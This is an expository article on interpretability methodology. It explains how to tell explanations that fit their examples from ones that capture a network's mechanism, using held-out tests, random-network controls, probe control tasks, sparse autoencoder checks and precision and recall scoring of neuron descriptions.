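# Telling explanations that memorize inputs from explanations that capture mechanisms

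## What does it mean for an explanation to memorize its inputs?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. People design a network's training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. So researchers propose explanations, which are claims about how a network turns inputs into outputs. An explanation can be a sentence, a diagram of the parts involved, a simpler model or an algorithm. It can match every example researchers looked at and still be wrong about the network.

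A network computes in stages, or layers, and the numbers it produces at a layer for a given input are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP blocks between the attention layers transform the numbers at each position separately. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", that researchers take one unit, or one direction in the activations, to represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also requires that changing the feature change the behavior that goes with it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. In an ablation, a researcher removes one component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input, and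 observes how the output changes. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out a task, according to the researchers who identified it. Researchers use all of these tools to look for the mechanism, which is the computation that produces a behavior and would go on producing it on inputs nobody has examined yet.

### One network, two explanations

For example, a network might add two digits and drop the tens digit, so that 7 and 5 give 2. There are 100 possible inputs. A researcher runs the network on 60 of them, the discovery set, and uses the answers to come up with an explanation. The researcher sets aside the other 40 pairs as the held-out set.

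Explanation A is a lookup table that lists the network's answer for each of the 60 pairs and gives 0 for any other input. Explanation B is a rule that adds the digits and keeps the last digit of the sum.

Explanations A and B both score 60 out of 60 on the discovery set. The researcher then tests them on the 40 held-out pairs. B is right on all 40, while A is right on about 4, because one pair in ten has a sum that ends in 0. A is a memorizing explanation because it matches the examples used to build it but does not predict the network's behavior on other examples.

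Philosophers will recognize explanation A from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, in which he imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) retell the puzzle in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. Everything this person has done so far fits addition, but it fits "quus" equally well, where quus agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's skeptic holds that no fact about past use settles which of the two the person meant. An interpretability researcher, however, can still run the network, and can decide between A and B with 40 more runs. This works only because the example is tiny. A language model accepts more prompts than anyone could try, and for any finite set of tests, some quus-like explanation passes all of them but is wrong about other prompts.

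Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a set of rivals like these an equivalence class, meaning hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the interactions available. A and B are in the same class after 60 runs but not after 100. Even then, B's class contains more than one hypothesis, because a network could match B either by computing a sum or by looking up 100 stored answers. No amount of feeding it digits would reveal which, so someone has to look inside the network to find out.

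### Whether the model generalizes is a different question

We can also apply both explanations to a different network that never learned to add. This network memorized the same 60 answers during training and responds arbitrarily to the other 40 pairs.

B is now false of the network. It is still perfectly good arithmetic! But it agrees with this network on only about 4 of the held-out pairs, by luck. The 60 rows of the table, meanwhile, are an accurate account of what the network has learned. (The table's bottom line is wrong, and ought to read "for anything else, no telling".)

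| Out of the 40 held-out pairs | Network that adds | Network that memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Network gives the correct sum | 40 | about 4 |
| Explanation A matches the network | about 4 | about 4 |
| Explanation B matches the network | 40 | about 4 |

The top row compares the network's output with the right answer, to test whether the network generalizes to the world. In the two rows below it, an explanation's prediction is compared with the network's output, whether or not that output is the correct sum, to test whether the explanation generalizes to the network. People easily confuse the two tests, I suspect because the person explaining a network usually knows the task already, writes down the task's rule, and finds the network's good test scores reassuring.

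The right-hand column also shows a limit of held-out testing. Testing on new inputs exposes B, but the table cannot score well on them, because no short rule predicts arbitrary answers. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the network has no regularity to explain.

Real networks can memorize their training examples. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts, a network with more free parameters than training examples can in theory memorize them all, and experiments published in 2017 showed large networks fitting even random labels perfectly. A network that generalizes broadly can also memorize some examples, in which case the true explanation is part rule and part table. A network can even go from memorizing to using a rule. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, describes networks that learn modular addition,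 which is the digit example with some other number in place of ten. They reach 100 percent accuracy on their training examples while doing poorly on unseen sums, and only later begin to get the unseen sums right, a shift known as grokking. Explanation B would be false of such a network early on and true of it later, even though its training score was perfect the whole time.

How much the new inputs differ from the old ones also matters. In-distribution inputs are of the same kind as the training or discovery data, while out-of-distribution inputs are not. Barman and colleagues tested models on addition and found that their answers were nearly perfect at the number lengths seen in training, but that performance collapsed on longer numbers. "This model adds" is a good explanation of those models only up to a certain length. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann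 and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using only strings on which two different rules agree. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of that kind, but they split into groups on strings where the rules disagreed. Testing on more strings of the original kind could not have shown which rule a given network followed.

Faithfulness is the usual word for how well an explanation matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. B is the more plausible of the two explanations whichever network is being explained, so plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language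 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may disagree. In the digit example, the proxy is the match on 40 held-out pairs, and even a perfect match does not rule out stored answers.

(There is yet another sense of "generalize" in this literature. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one model carries over to other models. B could be entirely true of one network and false of its neighbor.)

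### Three ways to memorize

A table with 60 rows is easy to spot. Explanations in published research memorize less openly, and they do it in roughly three ways.

One way is to overfit the sample by picking up a coincidence among the examples. Suppose the researcher had happened to draw only pairs whose sum is below ten, of which there are 55. The explanation "the network adds the digits", which leaves out dropping the tens digit, fits all 55 and fails on the remaining 45. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, contains a real case from two-digit addition. The hypothesis was that the model holds a variable for the carry, the 1 that passes from the ones column to the tens column. It was tested with an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state with the one the network computes on another input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.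 The output did change as predicted when the intervention was made in the middle layers, at the last position of the prompt. But in the pairs of inputs behind that result, the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer. On random pairs, where the answer did not depend on the carry, the intervention failed completely, so the experiment had probably located the tens digit instead. Intervening on a network is normally better evidence than observing it, but it did not prevent the error here because the coincidence was in the choice of inputs.

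An explanation can also restate the input or the output. Suppose a network receives the pair 7 and 5, and someone explains that it is processing a 7 and a 5. This is true, but it is also true of any other network that receives the same pair, and a person with no access to the network could have written it. "The network answers 2 because it has settled on 2" restates the output in the same way. Testing the explanation on held-out inputs doesn't detect this kind of memorizing, because each new input can be restated just as accurately. We can detect it by asking how much the explanation adds to what the prompt and the answer already show.

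The last way an explanation can memorize its inputs is through a mapping flexible enough to fit anything. Many explanations need a mapping, such as a probe, to translate between the activations and the explanation's own terms. Suppose the researcher claims that some layer of the digit network holds the sum, and allows any function from activations to sums. As long as the 60 pairs produce 60 different patterns of activations, some function will send each pattern to its correct sum, no matter what the layer computes. The lookup table is then in the mapping rather than in the explanation. This is one reason to try the same thing on a network with random weights. A mapping that only memorizes the 60 pairs will fail on held-out pairs, but one powerful enough to read off the two digits and learn addition will get them right, because it does the adding itself. Joshi and colleagues make the same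 distinction for a probe that detects when a model is about to refuse a request, which shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer but leaves open whether the layer computes it.

### Prediction and accommodation

In the digit example, the researcher built both explanations from the same 60 answers, so why should a perfect score on those answers count for less in A's case?

Philosophers of science have argued about this since the nineteenth century. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to William Whewell, who thought a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought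 such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

With ten possible answers to each of 60 inputs, the network could have produced any of 10<sup>60</sup> records. The researcher would have filled in the table to match whichever one it produced, so the table's perfect score was certain before the network ran and gives no evidence about the other 40 pairs. Rule B matches only one of the possible records, so it could have failed on any of the 60 inputs, but it was right on all of them.

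On this view the fault lies in the freedom to adjust, and the order of events matters only as a clue to it. That is close to the position of Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, who suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on the first part and predicts the rest accurately; Annie Accommodator sees everything before she proposes hers. If an onlooker can inspect both theories and weigh fit against complexity, it makes no further difference who predicted what. For the weighing they use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

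log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. If we apply this penalty loosely to the digits, A scores 60 points worse than B, because the two fit equally well but A has 60 adjustable entries and B has none. The number of bits needed to write down a table is closely related to this penalty. If the onlooker cannot inspect the theories, though, Penny's record is evidence that she did not overfit, and Annie has no comparable evidence.

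In interpretability, there is usually no way to count how much freedom a researcher had to fit an explanation to its examples. A one-sentence description of a neuron has no parameter count, and neither does a circuit chosen after its discoverer tried several thresholds and prompt sets. The freedom comes from the search, which readers can't see. Success on inputs not used in the search is therefore the best available sign that the explanation wasn't simply fitted to the examples.

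Accommodation still has value. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class average, which is computed from the students' scores and so is bound to fit them, yet could hardly be better supported. A's 60 rows are likewise beyond doubt as a record of 60 answers, but the bottom line is open to doubt. Part of the data can also fix a free parameter while the rest tests the result, as John Worrall's account in the same encyclopedia article allows. Suppose B had said only "add, and keep the remainder after dividing by some number". Two pairs are enough to fix that number at ten (7 and 5 giving 2, 3 and 4 giving 7), and the other 58 then test the rule, even though the researcher had all 60 from the start.

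On Dellsén's definition, what matters is whether the data shaped the hypothesis, not whether they existed before it. The network's answers to the 40 held-out pairs can therefore be recorded long before the explanation is written and still test it. Once the researcher checks an explanation against them, revises it, and checks again, they belong to the discovery set. Dellsén also sees an advantage in accommodation, since data that came before the hypothesis are less open to the suspicion that someone manipulated them to suit it. A milder form of that worry applies to anyone who writes an explanation before picking the test inputs, because it is easy to pick inputs on which the explanation will do well. Drawing the 40 pairs at random at the outset prevents this, and checking against them only once keeps them out of the discovery set.

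## Why is a good fit weak evidence for an explanation?

A good fit can be weak evidence even if nobody adjusted the explanation to its examples. Many incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. The usual methods also produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing, so a convincing explanation may reflect the method or the input rather than anything the network learned.

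### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count the explanations of a network that meet the field's criteria. This is possible only for very small networks, so they trained one to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three units each between input and output. An explanation had to specify an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and which units carried out each gate.

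They searched in both directions that researchers use with larger models. Starting from the network, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units with gates that matched the units' activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took two formulas for XOR and searched for units that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both formulas fit perfectly, in 159 placements in total.

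Some of these explanations differ less than you would expect from the totals. For a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 labelings of one circuit. In several of them, one unit computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), another computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), and a unit in the next layer reads both. That unit's activations fit the labels "NAND or NOR" and "copy the NAND" equally well, because the two labels disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input produces. We could call this one explanation in two wordings. Other disagreements matter in practice. In the same network, the formula "A or B, but not both" fits perfectly whether we place the "A or B" step in the first or the third unit of the first layer. Anyone who wanted to disable that step would need to know whether it was in the first unit, the third, or both.

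The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. The counts fell as they trained networks on more gates at once, up to four, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer rival explanations.

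Could we simply choose the smallest circuit? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux and others, shows why this can fail, using a network simple enough to write on one line:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

In a simple network, the input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either copy is 1. If we delete either unit, the output is still right for both inputs, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B}, and no general preference can choose between them, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. Both circuits are also incomplete, because each omits one of the network's two pathways, either of which is enough to produce the right output.

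We can tell these circuits apart by intervening on the network. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but circuit {B} predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. We knew which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and finding an intervention that reveals it is an unsolved problem.

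New inputs alone may not break such ties. In a 2026 repetition of the XOR experiment, on a network with two units per layer, the two best circuits stayed nearly tied on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. In another network, trained without noise, the circuits did differ, but one held up better under noise and another did better on the distant inputs.

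These are toy networks, and large models might be different, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away at scale. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In language models, two attempts to extract the circuit for a task often produce different circuits too. They conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and they leave open how much this matters. Any explanation that helps people predict or steer a network is enough if that is all they want, but knowing what the network computes requires stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for every part that the explanation leaves out.

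### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain where activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 10,000 independent volumes that contain only noise, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive in each, we will get about 500 false positives.

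*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for the equivalent result in AI, where researchers apply a method to a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. An early case involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that some of these maps still looked plausible after they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. The maps largely reproduce the image, and people find them convincing because the object is visible in them.

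The position paper reports a result like the salmon study's for BERT, a 2018 language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5 percent threshold. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove these correlations, as it did in the salmon study. But a simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen, and correcting for multiple comparisons will not remove that result.

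So the paper proposes that we treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first chooses the questions that the explanation should answer, for example "what would the output be if this unit were 0?". The researcher also chooses which explanations to allow and how to score errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

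Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest L, the task is identifiable, meaning that enough data could in principle single that explanation out. In the example with two copies, the task becomes identifiable only when the questions include interventions on A and B. If a task is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not break the tie, and the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations.

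The estimate also needs a null hypothesis, an explicit alternative in which the mechanism is absent. To construct one, we can randomize the weights, apply the same method again, and record its score. After doing this B times, we compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. The lowest possible p is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100, so the test doesn't require many.

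One objection is that interpretability needs better methods more than it needs statistics, but the paper answers that many of these methods, such as limits on a probe's capacity, are already statistical remedies, which researchers have been introducing one case at a time. The paper doesn't dispute the possible realist objection that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever the statistics look like, but a realist still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses.

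### Controls for probes

A probe can fit well for at least two misleading reasons, each of which has its own control. The probe may be flexible enough to memorize the answers, or the information may already be in the input, in which case a good fit doesn't show that the network computed it.

For memorization, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. Suppose a probe reads the part of speech of each word from a model's activations. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "quickly" always as a noun. There is no grammar in these labels. The only way to score well on new sentences is to have memorized which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang then define

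selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, suppose one probe scores 97 percent on real labels and 92 percent on random ones, while a simpler probe scores 95 and 70. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and the second 25. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its accuracy is better evidence about the activations because it is much worse at memorizing. Low selectivity means that a probe could have done nearly as well without any grammatical information in the activations, though they may still contain some. Probes can also be compared by counting the bits needed to describe their results.

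Randomizing the network deals with information that was in the input all along. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 random copies of the model:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer is far better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
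| Part of speech (BERT) | Large effects over always guessing the commonest label | Only the middle layers are better, by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | Far better than guessing, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

In the test on places, the random copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. From the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38 percent after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have concluded that the layers produced location information that was mostly already in the embeddings.

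### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature, and there are often tens of thousands, so researchers commonly have a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activates it. They then check whether a language model can use the description to recognize other text that activates the feature.

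In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word occurred. Scores then dropped to near chance.

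That last result suggests that the scores come from consistent inputs. If a word always enters the network as the same numbers, even random layers will turn it into a recognizable pattern. One feature of a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", though the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). In the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers, and some of those broad features still had accurate descriptions. The average score doesn't show this difference between random and trained networks.

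A defender of sparse autoencoders can therefore say that the features found in random networks are real. A simple case supports this. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz plus some noise, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is WDz plus transformed noise, which is still a mixture of the same few features, with new directions. A sparse autoencoder that recovers these features has correctly described the activations, even though training did not produce them. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and do not claim that sparse autoencoders miss what trained networks learn, but they object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation. They also point to earlier work on chess, where sparse autoencoders did considerably better on trained networks than on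 random ones. One possible reason for the difference is that useful concepts in language tend to appear rarely and coincide with particular words, which may not be true in chess.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized the autoencoder. They first tested four standard autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 67 percent of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those three found only 3. The fourth design found 99.9 percent of the features, but only 43 percent on more realistic data, where some features were much more common than others. An autoencoder's dictionary of features can evidently fit activations quite well even when its entries are wrong.

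Korznikov and colleagues used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose dictionary entries had to stay close to random starting directions. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a single feature that predicts a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model by changing features. These close scores are weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than they seem, because the restricted entries could still learn a good deal. They could move until their cosine similarity to the starting direction was 0.8, which leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 to some quite different direction. Learning the dictionary does help on some measures. When the researchers froze it completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share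 of variation that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But on finding a single predictive feature, the frozen dictionary tied with the learned one at 0.70 in one comparison, probably because some of its tens of thousands of entries will match any concept by luck.

Learned features sometimes clearly outperform random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses learned features to match terms, for example between biomedical vocabularies, and gives more weight to rare features. A random dictionary with the same width and weighting did worse than the model's raw activations. On the biomedical tasks, the learned features beat the random dictionary by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since 11 percent of the random features never became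 active on the sample used to set their threshold, but random features with the same weighting clearly don't account for the result.

### What a control can rule out

A control rules out one alternative explanation. If a probe does better on a trained network than on 100 random ones, the result doesn't come from the input and the architecture alone. If it does no better, the property may still be present in the activations, but the test gives no evidence that training put it there. Comparing with random networks can't distinguish circuit {A} from circuit {B}, because both fit the trained network perfectly.

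Controls can also expose a test that is too easy to pass. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where researchers often want to reduce a system to a simpler description that can predict its own future values. The description "everything is always zero" does this perfectly, and it passed the usual test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. New data would not reveal the problem, because the description's values would still be zero, as predicted. It failed on all 129 systems once it also had to preserve measurements of the original system.

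The same paper shows that passing a test that rejects every fake can be weak evidence for an explanation. It trained sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models and linked each feature to the token that came next most often, relative to its overall frequency, when the feature was active. All 16 fake features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real ones, failed this test. The paper then removed each of the real features with the strongest links from the model's activations. If a feature contributes specifically to predicting its token, removing it should hurt those predictions more than others. This happened for 45 percent of the 405 features that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5 percent of comparison features that were active about as often and as strongly. The links therefore carry real information, but more than half of the evaluated features failed the second test after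 passing the first.

Some of those failures may be caused by the second test itself. To check, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* removed directions chosen because they should affect the token in question. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 percent of these directions and supported 40 percent of the real features. In the larger model, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so a failure there is hard to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a similar check on artificial data, using a perfect autoencoder made from the true features and versions with random or shuffled weights. A useful benchmark should rank the perfect autoencoder above the others.

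## Do descriptions of neurons and features predict activity on new text?

When Heap and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, they graded each feature's description by whether a language model could use it to recognize new text that activates the feature. Researchers test descriptions of neurons, the individual units in a network's MLP blocks, in much the same way as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. If a neuron responds to French, as its description claims, then new French passages should activate it and English ones shouldn't.

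### From passages to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing of descriptions at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. For each neuron, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on a large collection of text and find the passages where the neuron is most active.
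2. Show GPT-4 some of these passages, with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other passages, and have it predict the activation at each token. Researchers call this step simulation.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

If a is the real activation at a token and s is the simulated one, the score is

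score = average of (a − mean of a)(s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

The score is 1 if GPT-4's simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, even if the scale differs, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the neuron's responses. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on out-of-distribution text, because it only describes a correlation.

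### Why the choice of passages matters

Testing a description only on passages that strongly activate the neuron measures recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers, but not precision, the share of covered inputs that activate the neuron. A description that is too broad can therefore score well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary neuron that is active only for pets and six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" would cover all six pictures, but only the dogs and the cat activate the neuron.

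| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

If we look only at the three pictures that activate the neuron, we measure only recall, so "animal" and even "picture" score as well as "pet". *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper on asking crowd workers to judge descriptions, finds that most existing evaluations have this flaw.

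Adding random passages helps, because a description that covers everything will wrongly predict activity on them. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each description on five strongly activating passages and five random ones. But random passages rarely contain near misses. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000", which GPT-4 describes as responding to the years 2000 and 2001. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is

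1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.005

So the mistake would go unnoticed about 99.5 percent of the time, even though the neuron does not respond to one of the two years in its description.

### Treating a description as a classifier

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because a model has to predict a number for every token. In 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, proposed detection scoring, which takes less. A language model reads the description and some whole passages, then picks out the passages that should activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the range from weak to strong activation, and 20 random passages that didn't activate it. Detection needed about 725 prompt tokens for every five passages, compared with about 24,000 for simulation. The average of the detection score and the score from a related test had a correlation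 of 0.61 with simulation scores.

EleutherAI explains precision and recall with a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". (Bills and colleagues had found a "don't stop" neuron in their own project and noticed that descriptions tended to be too broad.) Suppose that out of 10,000 passages, 30 contain "don't stop", 20 contain "won't stop", and 150 contain "stop" in some other context. The feature is active on the 50 passages in the first two groups.

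The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers 200 passages, including all 50 active ones, so its recall is 50/50 = 1 and its precision is 50/200 = 0.25. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It covers 30 passages, all of them active, so its precision is 30/30 = 1 and its recall is 30/50 = 0.6.

Several formulas combine the two kinds of error into one score. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, namely the share of active passages that we classify correctly and the share of inactive ones. We can also compute the correlation between the description's yes-or-no predictions and whether the feature was active. Over all 10,000 passages, the results are:

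| Description | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The broad description beats the narrow one on balanced accuracy, even though it is wrong on three quarters of the passages it covers. Its 150 mistakes make up only 1.5 percent of the 9,950 inactive passages, so they hardly affect the average. If we tested only 20 random inactive passages, there would be about a 74 percent chance that none contained "stop", and the broad description would then get a perfect score. That chance would be higher in most real text, where "stop" is much less common than in this example.

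EleutherAI noted that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, so it also took counterexamples from passages that activate similar features, which are more likely to be near misses. In another test, a language model wrote new passages from the description, and EleutherAI checked whether they activated the feature. A significant fraction of descriptions failed, either because they left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples. This test can miss descriptions that are too narrow, which is the opposite of detection's weakness. If a feature responds to "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", a model given the description "'stop' after 'don't'" will write passages that all activate the feature, and the
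test won't reveal that "won't" is missing.

The passages used to write a description matter too. For features in GPT-2, descriptions based only on the strongest activations did worse than those based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths. The first kind were too narrow and missed what the feature did when it was weakly active.

### Which scores can we trust?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring metrics by making good descriptions worse. They started with labels showing which inputs contain the concept that a neuron represents. To imitate a description that is too narrow, they deleted half of the labels at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they doubled the number of labels by adding new ones to random inputs. They considered a metric usable only if its score fell in both cases for more than 90 percent of neurons.

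Only five metrics passed, including F1 and correlation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added random labels, recall never fell, and balanced accuracy fell for just 54 percent of neurons in vision and language models. The results were nearly the same when they added broader, meaningful categories instead. Most failures came from rare concepts, as in the "stop" example. For idealized neurons active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels.

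The results for correlation show how the choice of passages affects a metric when the formula stays the same. On a broad sample of inputs, correlation fell for 99.9 percent of neurons after the researchers added labels. It fell for only 60 percent when half the inputs were strongly activating and half were random, as in Bills and colleagues' work. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons whose meanings were already known. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, but dropped to 0.66 with the half-and-half sample, slightly below recall.

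The 2023 formula holds up well, and the problem comes from the sampling, which would be hard to avoid in some cases. If a feature is active on one passage in 100,000, a random sample needs hundreds of thousands of passages to include even a few active ones, and a person or a model has to judge whether the description applies to each passage.

### One neuron in four datasets

All of these tests assume that the new passages resemble the text where the description will be used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed what can happen when this assumption fails. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two collections from Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most.

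On Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, its top sentences began with dates, such as the day an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident description, and testing that description on more sentences from the same dataset could easily have confirmed it, because the pattern did exist in that dataset.

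To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences had activated anything or had been chosen at random. Two people judged each set.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction in the activations | 33 | 82% |
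| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron is not evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent something.

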